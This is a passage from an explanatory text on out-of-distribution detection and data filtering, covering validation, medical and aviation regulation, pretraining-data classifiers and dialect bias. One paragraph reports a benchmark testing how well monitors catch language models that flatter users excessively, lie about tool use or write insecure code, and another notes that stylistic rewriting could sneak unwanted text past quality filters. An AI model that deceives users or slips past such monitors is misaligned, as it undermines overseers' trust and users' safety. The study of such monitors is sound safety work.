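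In practice, listing the likely shifts limits the changes a detector has to handle, just as an assumption about foreign data does in the theory. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks often have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between ID and foreign inputs.

If the developer knows exactly where foreign inputs will come from, fitting a detector on that source is sensible, and the higher figures in Lee and Kang's table are the relevant ones. If the source is uncertain, fitting on several helps. With the unsorted class distances, the gap on ImageNet fell from 0.137 after fitting on one foreign dataset to 0.083 after fitting on four. The gap was still shrinking at four datasets, so the benchmark had too few to show where it would level off.

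### A sound validation protocol

The experiments suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to know how a detector will do in use:

1. List the likely shifts and collect examples of each, including variations that seem unimportant, such as ink in several colours. Include small shifts as well as large ones.
2. Check that the foreign examples really are foreign, unlike the memos in the benchmark of scanned documents. Anthony and colleagues left out detectors built on CLIP because its pretraining data probably included the test images or similar ones.
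3. Divide the foreign data by source, so that no dataset supplies examples for both fitting and testing. Then rotate the roles, so that each dataset serves as the unseen one in turn.
4. Choose the score, its constants and the threshold before looking at the final test data. A developer who tries 20 detectors on the test datasets and keeps the best will overestimate it, even if none of them was fitted on those datasets.
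5. Compare the result with a score that needs no foreign data, such as VarRatio or the largest softmax probability. If a fitted detector does no better on unseen datasets, use the simpler score.
6. Use the same network and classes as in the finished product, and report the results for each dataset at the chosen threshold, including the worst.

Current benchmarks do not always meet these conditions. Lee and Kang note that researchers also report test results on the datasets OpenOOD designates for validation. This overlap matters a great deal for a detector with many adjustable weights, though little for one with a single constant to tune.

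A large number of test images can also make a detector's expected performance on new sources look more certain than it is. Five foreign datasets with 10,000 images each allow a precise estimate of performance on those five sources, but they are only five examples of what a new source might be like. An average AUROC of 0.90 could come from five results near 0.90 or from four of 0.98 and one of 0.58, and a detector with the second set of results is a much riskier choice for a sixth source.

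Once the detector is in use, nobody labels which inputs are foreign, so developers can't calculate its AUROC directly. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from how clearly a new batch's scores separate into two groups, using the 150 datasets with known results to convert that separation into an AUROC. The method worked with as few as 50 samples. But two of their three ways of finding the groups became less accurate when the groups overlapped, or when one was much larger than the other, as is usual in a hospital that seldom receives foreign data.

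## At which stages of development a score is useful

An OOD detector is most obviously useful in the finished product, where it screens each input before anyone relies on the model's answer. Hodge and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical systems should also use OOD detectors at every other stage, from the first specification to the years after release. These developers have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The argument must hold for as long as the system runs, and scores can provide evidence for it throughout development and use. Hodge and colleagues base their proposal on a review of existing techniques and do not compare projects that used scores throughout with projects that used them only at the end, so it is unclear how much safety each extra stage adds.

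### Intended conditions and available data

Developers first write down the conditions in which a system should work, such as the heaviest rain or the strongest wind. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or operating domain, and safety claims apply only within it. The training data usually covers only part of the operating domain, and the model may learn only part of what the data contains.

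The traffic sign examples from earlier need different remedies. A Chinese sign is outside the European recogniser's operating domain, so the car should not rely on the model's answer. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the developers may need more pictures of it. If the model has failed to learn a common sign, they have to change the training.

A distance from the training data may be large for both the Chinese sign and the rare European one, so developers can't use it to decide which to exclude and which to photograph more often. The distance is small for the common sign, so only labelled tests will reveal the model's errors on it. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as out-of-distribution, although by the usual definition the common sign is a case of error on in-distribution data.

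Some inputs resemble the training data but lie outside the operating domain. For example, if a company trains a skin-lesion classifier partly on photographs of children but intends it only for adults, a check of the recorded age will exclude children whom a distance score would accept. Conversely, an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, as Hodge and colleagues warn, but the safety case does not cover it.

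### What to score at each stage

The table applies scoring to the stages that Hodge and colleagues describe.

| Stage | What developers score | Reference | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Expected conditions at each site, before there are any samples | The written operating domain | What to exclude, and how good the detector must be |
| Data management | The collected data and unlabelled samples from intended sites | The operating domain and the training data | What to collect or relabel |
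| Training | Validation examples, with each candidate model | The training data | Which model to keep, and where it needs more data |
| Verification | Test data that the developers have not used | The training data, with a fixed threshold | Whether to release the model, narrow its operating domain or go back a stage |
| Deployment | Unlabelled inputs from the actual site | The training data and earlier scores | Whether the threshold suits the site, and who receives alarms |
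| Monitoring | Each new input, and whole batches | The threshold for single inputs, the scores at release for batches | Whether to use an answer, call a person, investigate or retrain |

At the specification stage, Hodge and colleagues want a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a request for "a robust OOD detector". Engineers also have to plan early for what happens after an alarm, because handing control to a person or switching to a safe fallback affects the design of the whole system.

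In data management, a score built only from the training data cannot show what those data lack. If a collection contains no photographs of dark skin, none of its photographs will score as unusual for that reason. To find such gaps, developers have to compare the collection with the written operating domain or with samples from the intended sites. They also need to check the labels before fitting a detector. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detectors whose performance clearly fell when the training labels were unreliable.

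Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout useful for verification but insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation. A running system also needs monitors that work at different speeds, because its surroundings can change in a second, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or over weeks, as with the crops around a farm robot.

### Built-in and wrapped detectors

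Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it is part of the model and a wrapper if it is a separate algorithm around the model. The largest softmax probability is a filter, since the classifier calculates it anyway. A second network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs is a wrapper.

A built-in detector saves computation, but its performance depends on the classifier. A change that makes the classifier more accurate can make its confidence less informative, as CutMix did on CIFAR-100. Developers therefore have to test the detector again and reset its threshold every time they retrain the classifier.

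Developers can design a wrapped detector for a particular purpose, including finding errors on familiar inputs, but they then have to build, test and maintain a second component. Many wrappers also work with only one model, so developers who replace the classifier have to fit the wrapper again.

The two types are sometimes hard to tell apart. Hodge and colleagues list autoencoders as filters in data management and as wrappers in verification. They also classify the Mahalanobis score as a wrapper, although it relies on the classifier's own embeddings and so can't detect differences that those embeddings don't capture. SAGE is more independent because it has its own encoder. For a developer who wants a second safeguard, whether the detector and the classifier share features matters more than whether the detector is a separate program.

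### A skin-lesion classifier at a second hospital

A hypothetical project shows how to divide the data. A company has 40,000 labelled photographs of skin lesions from one hospital and wants to sell a classifier to a second hospital, which provides 4,000 more. Two clinics supply photographs of rashes, which the classifier does not cover. When the company divides the data, it keeps all of a patient's photographs in the same part.

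| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| First hospital, 28,000 photographs | Training the classifier and fitting the detector |
| First hospital, 4,000 | Choosing among versions of the classifier and setting a provisional threshold |
| First hospital, 8,000 | Untouched until verification |
| Second hospital, 1,000 | Measuring accuracy there, then joining the detector's reference set |
| Second hospital, another 1,000 | Setting the final threshold |
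| Second hospital, 2,000 | Untouched until verification |
| Rashes from one clinic | Choosing among detectors |
| Rashes from the other clinic | Untouched until verification |

**Specification.** The company and the second hospital agree on adult patients, ten types of lesion, and photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. The second hospital sometimes uses phones instead, so they decide to exclude phone pictures with a simple rule. They require the detector to catch at least 90% of rashes while wrongly flagging about 5% of suitable photographs.

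**Data management.** The company uses a pretrained network to measure how much 5,000 unlabelled photographs from the second hospital differ from the training photographs. The provisional threshold flags 5% of the first hospital's validation photographs but 30% of the second hospital's photographs. Staff look through the flagged photographs and find that most come from a dermatoscope with bluer light.

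**Training.** To find out whether the blue light affects accuracy, the company tests the classifier on the first 1,000 labelled photographs from the second hospital. It is right on 89% of the flagged photographs and 90% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The light makes photographs look unfamiliar without noticeably reducing accuracy. If accuracy on the flagged photographs had been 70%, the company would have needed to train on pictures with this light.

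The company could now raise the threshold until the detector flags only 5% of the second hospital's photographs, but this would also leave more rashes unflagged. Instead, it adds the 1,000 photographs to the detector's reference set, so that blue light counts as familiar, and sets the threshold on the next 1,000. These have to be different photographs because a photograph in the reference set is at distance zero from itself.

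During **verification**, people who did not build the system test it on the untouched data, with all settings fixed. Suppose the detector meets its targets but the classifier does badly on lesions on the soles of the feet. The company can exclude soles from the operating domain, or collect more photographs of them and retrain. If it retrains, the test results have influenced the product, so the next verification needs new photographs.

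**Deployment.** For a month, the system processes new patients' photographs without showing doctors the results. If the hospital's software compresses images in an unexpected way, the share of photographs flagged as out-of-distribution may reveal the problem before it affects a patient.

During monitoring, the detector scores each photograph, and the company tracks the share it flags each week. When the hospital buys a new camera and the share jumps, the company labels some of the new photographs and measures accuracy again. It retrains only if accuracy has fallen.

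### How many alarms are right

Scoring every input after deployment can create a lot of work for little benefit. Suppose the system receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of them out-of-distribution, and the detector performs as specified.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15%) are correct. A dermatologist who spends five minutes on each would need 49 hours to review them all, or about half an hour for every OOD photograph found. The reviews are worthwhile if finding one such photograph is worth more than 6.5 reviews. If the classifier would have been right on half of the OOD photographs anyway, preventing one misclassification takes 13 reviews.

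A stricter threshold leaves fewer alarms to check but misses more OOD photographs. If the detector wrongly flags only 1% of ID photographs and catches 60 of the OOD ones, it raises 159 alarms, of which 38% are correct, but misses 40 OOD photographs instead of ten. Adding monitors catches more OOD photographs but leaves more alarms to check. Three independent monitors that each flag 5% of ID photographs would together flag about 14%, or 1,412 photographs. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring several aspects of a system at once, so developers need a false-alarm limit for the whole set of monitors as well as for each one.

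The amount of work an alarm creates also depends on who handles it. If a picture is blurred, a nurse can take another while the patient is still in the room, but an unknown disease needs a dermatologist. If a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, an alarm only means ignoring the classifier. If the hospital bought the classifier to avoid those examinations, every alarm makes one necessary again. The vendor may choose the threshold, but the hospital's staff do the extra work, and they may start to dismiss alarms if more than five in six are false.

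The same alarms can be much more informative as a group. If all 10,000 photographs were ID, the detector would flag about 500, with a standard deviation of 22. A total of 585 is almost four standard deviations higher, which suggests that something has changed even though most individual alarms are false. Manufacturers use a similar method, statistical process control, to tell normal variation from a fault, and Hodge and colleagues list it as a technique for monitoring shifts. The method works only if the company knows the normal rate precisely. If the company set the 5% rate using 1,000 photographs, the rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 70 photographs in 10,000, so an excess of 85 could still be chance.

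The base rate is less of an obstacle before release. In data management, staff can look at only the 50 most unusual photographs, and no patient is waiting for the result. The argument for restraint therefore applies mainly to putting an alarm on every input by default.

### Unfamiliar conversations with language models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off when they monitor conversations. Many use a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe conversations, but it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors can help. They excluded seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools, from the training set of their benchmark, MOOD, and then tested the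 monitors on those seven. They added the OOD score to the guard model's score, using a weight chosen without OOD data, and set the threshold so that the combined score flagged 1% of safe ID conversations.

With one nine-billion-parameter model, the guard alone caught 39% of the unsafe conversations, averaged over the seven test sets. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%, and then adding perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, raised it to 46%. The gain was uneven, and for insecure computer code the guard alone caught nothing and the best combination caught less than 2%.

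The 1% false-alarm rate did not hold for unfamiliar but harmless conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 8%, and average recall stayed at 45%. Developers can thus remove a source of false alarms with little effort once they have found it, as the company did with the blue light. The Swahili conversations were the only unfamiliar but harmless ones in the benchmark.

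### What regulators ask in medicine

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers both operating limits and input monitoring. Its recommendations are not binding, and it was still a draft in July 2026. An FDA official said in April that the agency planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported.

For data management, FDA wants manufacturers to show that their data represents the intended patients, equipment and conditions of use. It warns that models can learn shortcuts, such as rulers in photographs of melanoma. Manufacturers should keep test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. By that standard, the invented company has too little evidence to sell its classifier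 more widely, because it used photographs from both hospitals in development and so even the untouched photographs come from development sites.

Manufacturers should also describe any quality-control algorithm that checks input data, and explain how its criteria fit the intended use and how they set its thresholds. This would cover an OOD detector but does not oblige a manufacturer to have one. FDA also recommends testing how well a device performs under foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it.

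After release, manufacturers should watch for changes in performance and for possible causes, including shifts in input data, changes in the patient population and corrupted records. The agency notes that such changes do not always put patients at risk. It generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require a plan for a new type of device or for a device that needs full premarket approval.

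Retraining a model after an alarm can require permission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to a device with premarket approval generally need a supplementary application, unless the change follows a plan agreed in advance and the device remains safe and effective. A company that expects its monitor to lead to retraining therefore has a reason to plan the retraining before release.

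### What regulators ask in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more emphasis on the operating domain. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask applicants. What are the boundaries of the intended operational domain, and what should the system not be used for? Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? How does the operator detect and manage data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment? None of these questions requires a particular score.

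A 2024 concept paper gave more detailed guidance, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025), engineers at the German Aerospace Center, interpret the certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be monitored during operation and checked against the training distribution. Under that reading, an aircraft needs both a rule for the operating domain and a comparison with the training data.

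Translating assumptions about a whole system into a domain for its machine-learning component is still difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this. For example, a developer may know that an aircraft will land in light rain but still have to decide how many rainy images to collect and how much water on the lens the network must tolerate.

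The rules are also still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released for comment a third version of its concept paper, which now also covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, has been drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft and aims to publish it on 31 December 2026.

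## Whether unusual data should be removed from training or added to it

An out-of-distribution score can flag unusual records in a training set as well as unusual inputs to a finished model. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, a flagged record might be a damaged file, a melanoma that someone labelled benign, a picture of a shoe, or a valid picture of a lesion that few patients have. Removing the damaged file and the shoe should improve the training set, and so should correcting or deleting the wrong label. Removing the picture of the rare lesion would leave the model with even fewer examples of that lesion, so developers should keep it and perhaps collect more.

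Hodge and colleagues attribute gaps in a model's coverage to both erroneous and insufficient data. Errors can come from a camera that produces blurred images or software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. Data can be scarce because a situation is too dangerous or expensive to record often. A filter that deletes all unusual data reduces the errors but worsens the scarcity.

Schreyer and colleagues suggest two opposing uses of SAGE during development: identifying outliers, and showing the model its most unusual training examples more often. They did not retrain a model to test either use, and their experiments filtered only the inputs to finished models. Removing low-scoring images from a finished model's own training set raised its measured accuracy on the rest. This shows that unusual images are harder for the model, but both damaged images and rare ones can be hard.

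### Finding wrong labels

Similarity scores are poorly suited to finding wrong labels. If someone labels a clear picture of a 7 as a 3, the picture still looks like other 7s. SAGE would probably give it an ordinary score, because none of its three measurements uses the label that came with the image.

Developers can use cross-validation to compare each example's label with the prediction of a model trained without that example. A disagreement suggests that either the label or the prediction is wrong.

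Suppose each of 10,000 records has one of two labels, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The model predicts the true label for 95% of the 9,600 records from a common group and about 60% of the 400 from a rare group. The developers flag every record whose label differs from the model's prediction.

| | Correct labels | Of these, flagged | Wrong labels | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 9,408 | 470 | 192 | 182 |
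| Rare group | 392 | 157 | 8 | 5 |

The method finds 187 of the 200 wrong labels, but it flags 814 records, so only 23% of the flags are right. Deleting all the flagged records would remove 5% of the common group's correctly labelled records and 40% of the rare group's. A person who checks the 814 flagged records can correct the wrong labels among them without losing any valid records, in far less time than it would take to check all 10,000.

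### Choosing text that resembles a target

Developers of language models start with text from the web, much of it badly formatted or uninformative. They can't check it all by hand, since one public collection contains 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They therefore use automatic filters to select most of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

One approach is to choose documents that together resemble a smaller target collection, such as Wikipedia and books. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, proposed a method called DSIR, which works as follows:

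1. Count the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document. To keep the list of counts short, assign every word and pair to one of 10,000 buckets.
2. Estimate how often each bucket occurs in the target collection and in the raw web text.
3. Give each document the weight w = p_target(z) / p_raw(z), where z is its list of counts.
4. Draw documents at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

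Suppose "theorem" is four times as common in the target as in the raw text, and "click" is a fifth as common. A document containing "theorem" twice and "click" once has a weight of 4 × 4 × 0.2 = 3.2, if everything else in it is equally common in both collections. A document twice as long with the same mix of words has a weight of 3.2², or about 10.2, although it resembles the target no more closely. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that DSIR has this length bias and tests a version that averages over a document's words and word pairs instead.

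Xie and colleagues used DSIR to choose 25 million passages for further training of the language model RoBERTa, separately for each of eight tasks involving scientific papers, news or reviews. The average F1 score was 82.2 without further training, 82.6 with randomly chosen passages, 83.5 with sources chosen by experts and 83.8 with DSIR. The task they selected passages for mattered more than the selection method. F1 was 6% lower on average when they used passages selected for the least suitable of the eight tasks instead of the task being tested.

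### How a quality classifier works

A more common approach is to train a classifier to recognise good documents. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect a small reference set of documents that the developers consider good.
2. Use a neural network to turn the reference documents and the web documents into embeddings.
3. Train a classifier to tell equal numbers of reference and web documents apart.
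4. Score every web document by how likely the classifier thinks it is to come from the reference set, and keep the highest-scoring fraction, for example 10%.

The ideal score from a classifier that separates these two datasets is p_ref / (p_ref + p_web), where p_ref and p_web are how common a document is in the reference set and on the web. A high score can therefore mean that a document is common in the reference set or that it is rare on the web. The table shows two invented types of document.

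| | Share of reference set | Share of web text | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Type B | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 | 0.95 |

Type A is five times as common in the reference set, but the classifier ranks type B higher. With a cut-off ratio of ten, the filter removes every type A document. DSIR uses a similar ratio to set each document's chance of selection, so about 1% of a small sample would be type A and 0.2% would be type B, as in the reference set.

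### What quality classifiers select

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the selected text resembles the reference set. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web text. With most reference sets, stricter selection raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped when the selection became too narrow.

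The same models often became worse at predicting the text of the reference set. For two of the reference sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted that text less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The researchers then divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter selection steadily improved predictions for the highest-scoring tenth but made them much worse for the lowest. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set too, and the text it scored highly was closer to the test questions.

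Nait Saada and colleagues also used a classifier to select the best 20% of the web text and treated this as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set, and a model trained on the top 1% of its selection reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtered data can be better than the reference set. However, the reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment mainly shows that a second, stricter filter helped. It does not show that web text is better than an equally large collection of carefully edited documents.

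They also propose a test of whether a filter measures quality. If it does, training on cleaner data should sometimes give better results even on dirtier data, because clean data is easier to learn from. They found this pattern when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they ranked documents by classifier score. They therefore see the classifier as a way to match the model to common tests, and recommend using it to remove bad documents at scale instead of searching for a small perfect subset.

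Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, show that style can affect a document's score even when the information stays the same. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the original information. Three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5 gave the new versions higher scores on average. With each classifier, 5–7% of the rewritten documents passed the usual cut-off of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or less. The rewriting may have made some documents clearer, so the higher scores are not necessarily all mistakes. But a website owner could use the same method to get unwanted text into training data.

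Part of the problem is the classifiers' training labels, which come from a larger language model. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary web pages.

### Results in other languages and with images

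Strict filtering is riskier when there is less text to choose from, because the model has to train on the same documents several times. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested this in German, and at every model size and training length it tried, repeated training on small, high-quality subsets gave better results than one pass over a larger, less filtered collection.

A classifier can also work outside the language it was trained on. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained billion-parameter models on English and 20 other languages, keeping the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. Data selected by a classifier trained only on English produced significantly better models than data not filtered by a quality classifier. Training the classifier on all the languages improved the models slightly more.

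Filtering does not always help. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large collection of images with text, used a model to rate the examples on four kinds of quality. None of the ratings worked as a filter, alone or in combination. The paper limits this conclusion to its own ratings, since other teams have reported gains from different filters.

A plausible score can fail in this way, so developers have to train models to find out whether a filter works. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small language models, did this before building its classifier. It trained a language model on candidate documents and kept as good examples only those that clearly improved the model.

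### When a filter removes half of a group

Average accuracy can improve even if a filter removes much of the data a model needs to learn about a rare group. Suppose 400 of 10,000 training records come from patients with a rare condition. If the developers drop the most unusual 5% of records, and 200 of those 500 come from the rare group, they lose half of that group's data.

| | Before filtering | Removed | After filtering |
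|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 300 (3%) | 9,300 |
| Rare group's share of the data | 4.0% | 40% | 2.1% |

Suppose the model's accuracy on the rare group falls from 80% to 70% as a result. The filter also removes some damaged records, so accuracy on everyone else rises from 95% to 95.5%. Overall accuracy rises from 94.4% to 94.5%, and a developer who looks only at this figure will keep the filter. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare condition, accuracy would fall from 87.5% to 82.8%.

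Some scores are especially likely to flag small groups. For example, if a class has only 60 training images, at least 40 of the 100 neighbours that SAGE uses must come from other classes. Images in the small class can then look isolated even if they closely resemble one another.

Experimental evidence suggests that a model needs examples of a group to be accurate on it. In the collision cross-section study, when researchers removed whole chemical classes from the training data, the average error for those classes nearly doubled. Removing half of a class would probably increase the error less. Yu and colleagues note that in image datasets designed to test changes in the mix of groups, models usually perform worst on the smallest group.

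Instead of removing rare records, developers can give them more weight in training. To make the rare group count for 20% of the original 10,000 records, they would multiply its errors by 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 and everyone else's by 0.80 / 0.96 = 0.83. This has two drawbacks. A wrong label in the rare group now does five times as much harm, so developers should check the labels first. The unequal weights also make the results less stable. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

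(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 16,667 = 6,000

An average over the weighted records is then only about as precise as an average over 6,000 equally weighted records, assuming the records vary equally. Weighting also adds no new patients, whereas collecting more records does. Yu and colleagues point out that evaluating a model by group can show which groups need more data.

### Filters and minority dialects

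Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report real figures similar to the example in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. One collection, C4, has an unfiltered version and a version without documents that contain words from a block list. Filtering removed about 8% of all documents, from 395 million to 365 million, but 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language, from 447,032 to 280,604.

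The 37% may overstate the loss of genuine speech. When native speakers read a sample of the documents, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. In the study's assessment, more than a quarter of the African American Language in C4 might also be inappropriate for a language model to generate. Some of the removals may therefore be justified, but filtering with a list of forbidden words doesn't separate those from the rest.

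Quality classifiers can have a stronger effect than a block list. The same study found African American Language in about 0.03% of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which a quality classifier selected for educational value. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality and found that most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language. The difference was particularly large for social media posts and song lyrics.

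Earlier research also found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured writing from larger, wealthier and urban schools, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten filters using website authors' self-descriptions, and *Who's in and who's out?* reports that removal rates varied with the authors' topics and regions.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters meant to remove harmful text. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, one filter, a list of sexual terms, flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. These percentages are therefore not the share of all such sentences that the list would remove. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less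 often. Two students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged.

These studies mostly measure what filters remove, not how the removal affects accuracy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on many tasks. It attributes this partly to data collection and quality filtering, which over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. These speakers may also write more of the web, so comparing groups can't show how much of the gap filtering caused.

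A 2024 experiment cited in *FineVision* comes closer to a direct test. Researchers trained models on images and text, keeping only images with English captions. The resulting models did better on tests centred on Western countries but worse for under-represented socioeconomic groups. As in the example with the rare condition, measuring only the favoured group would have made the filter look beneficial.

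### Rejecting shifted inputs or training for them

The choice between removing unusual data and learning from it also arises after training, when a model receives shifted inputs. Developers can train the model to handle these inputs or build a detector to reject them. Some methods make the model better at rejecting these inputs but worse at handling them.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about examples of outliers. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained using outlier exposure. The method improved detection of most unknown classes, though not handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes under covariate shift. A classifier that has learned to be uncertain about many unfamiliar images can also become uncertain about a familiar object with an unfamiliar appearance.

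Accuracy on ordinary test images fell significantly too, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found a negligible effect when they introduced the method. The two experiments used different outliers and networks, so developers need to measure the effect on accuracy for their own model.

Whether outlier exposure reduces errors overall depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose it lowers accuracy on shifted images by ten percentage points but raises the share of unknown-class images that the detector catches from 50% to 90%. If we ignore correct answers that the detector rejects, the method adds ten errors for every 100 shifted images and removes ten for every 25 images of unknown classes. It therefore reduces total errors only if the model receives more than one image of an unknown class for every four shifted images.

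Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model that copes with mild covariate shift, such as noisy images, than one that flags it. They add that engineers design networks to give the same answer when an image changes in ways that don't matter, such as an object moving to the left. Using the network's predictions to detect such changes conflicts with that design.

Anthony and colleagues reply that some covariate shifts make a reliable answer impossible, even though the classes stay the same. For example, an artefact can hide or distort what a doctor would need to see. A model may still name the right disease by luck, but in a high-risk setting they would discard that answer too. They add that collecting training examples of every possible artefact is impractical because of privacy and the number of artefacts. They accept that shifts range from harmless to disabling, with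 no universal boundary between the two.

The two positions are compatible if developers decide according to what the input still shows. If a specialist can make the diagnosis from a photograph with ink beside the lesion, the developers have reason to train the model on such photographs. If the ink covers the lesion, more training cannot restore what is missing, and the system should ask for another picture. Anthony and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy on images with purple ink, which shows that the classifier was unreliable on them, but we cannot infer from it how many of the photographs a specialist could still have read.

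Adding photographs with surgical ink to the training set could also teach the model to treat ink as a sign of cancer. To prevent this, the developers would need photographs of both harmless and cancerous lesions with ink, or software that adds ink to both equally often.

A separate detector leaves the classifier unchanged, so it avoids the drawback that Li and colleagues measured. Developers can keep the detector from rejecting shifted images that the classifier has learned to handle by adding those images to the detector's reference data, as the company did with the blue light.

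### Sorting flagged records and testing the result

For training data, a score works best as a way to choose which records people should check. They can sort each flagged record by asking the following questions in order:

1. Is the record damaged? Repair it if possible. Otherwise delete it, unless the finished model will receive similar inputs and an expert can still read this one.
2. Is the label wrong? Correct it, or set the record aside if experts can't agree on a label.
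3. Is the record outside the intended operating domain? Remove it from the classifier's training data, but consider keeping it as a foreign example for testing the detector.
4. Is the record valid and inside the domain? Keep it, however unusual it is. If the model is inaccurate on similar records, collect more of them or give them more weight.

Billions of web documents are too many to check in this way, but developers can check a random sample of the documents a filter removes and estimate what share are valid for each dialect, region or topic. If the filter removes many valid documents from one group, they can change the cut-off for that group or replace the filter.

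To find out whether the sorting was worthwhile, developers have to retrain the model. In the example with 10,000 records, they would compare five training sets:

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 original records | The starting point |
| Without the 500 most unusual | The effect of the automatic filter |
| Without 500 random records | Whether a smaller training set explains the change |
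| Without 200 random records from the rare group and 300 from everyone else | Whether the loss of rare records explains the change |
| With the 500 flagged records sorted by hand | Whether checking them was worth the work |

The fourth training set has the same number of records from each group as the second. If accuracy on the rare group is lower with the automatic filter than with this random removal, the unusual records contained information that the group's other records did not. If accuracy is higher, many of the records the filter removed were probably errors.

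The developers should train several models on each set with different random seeds, since the seed alone can change accuracy on a small group. They should test every model on the same unfiltered data, with labels that people have checked, and report accuracy for each group. A random test set of 1,000 records would contain only about 40 from the rare group. If accuracy on that group fell from 80% to 70%, the standard error of the difference would be nearly ten points, treating the two results as independent, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 400 test records from the rare group, the standard error would be about three points, small enough to detect the drop.

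## Whether scores make the testing of a model more trustworthy

Developers can also score the cases in a model's test set to find those that nearly repeat the training data, report errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and estimate accuracy at a site that has no labels. But they can use the same scores to drop the hardest test cases, which makes almost any model look better.

### Test cases that nearly repeat the training data

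A drug usually works by binding to a protein, and chemists train models to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind. Developers train many of these models on PDBbind, a database of 19,443 protein–ligand complexes (ligands bound to proteins) with measured binding strengths. A common test set is CASF2016, which has 285 complexes. Developers keep these complexes out of the training data, but the training data still contains near copies of many of them.

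Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test complex with every training complex. They measured how similar the two proteins' shapes are (TM, from 0 to 1), how similar the two ligands are (the Tanimoto similarity T, from 0 to 1), and how far apart the ligands lie once the proteins are aligned (d, in ångströms). They removed a training complex if all of these conditions held for some test complex:

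TM > 0.8, T + (1 − d) > 0.8, and binding strengths within 1 pK unit

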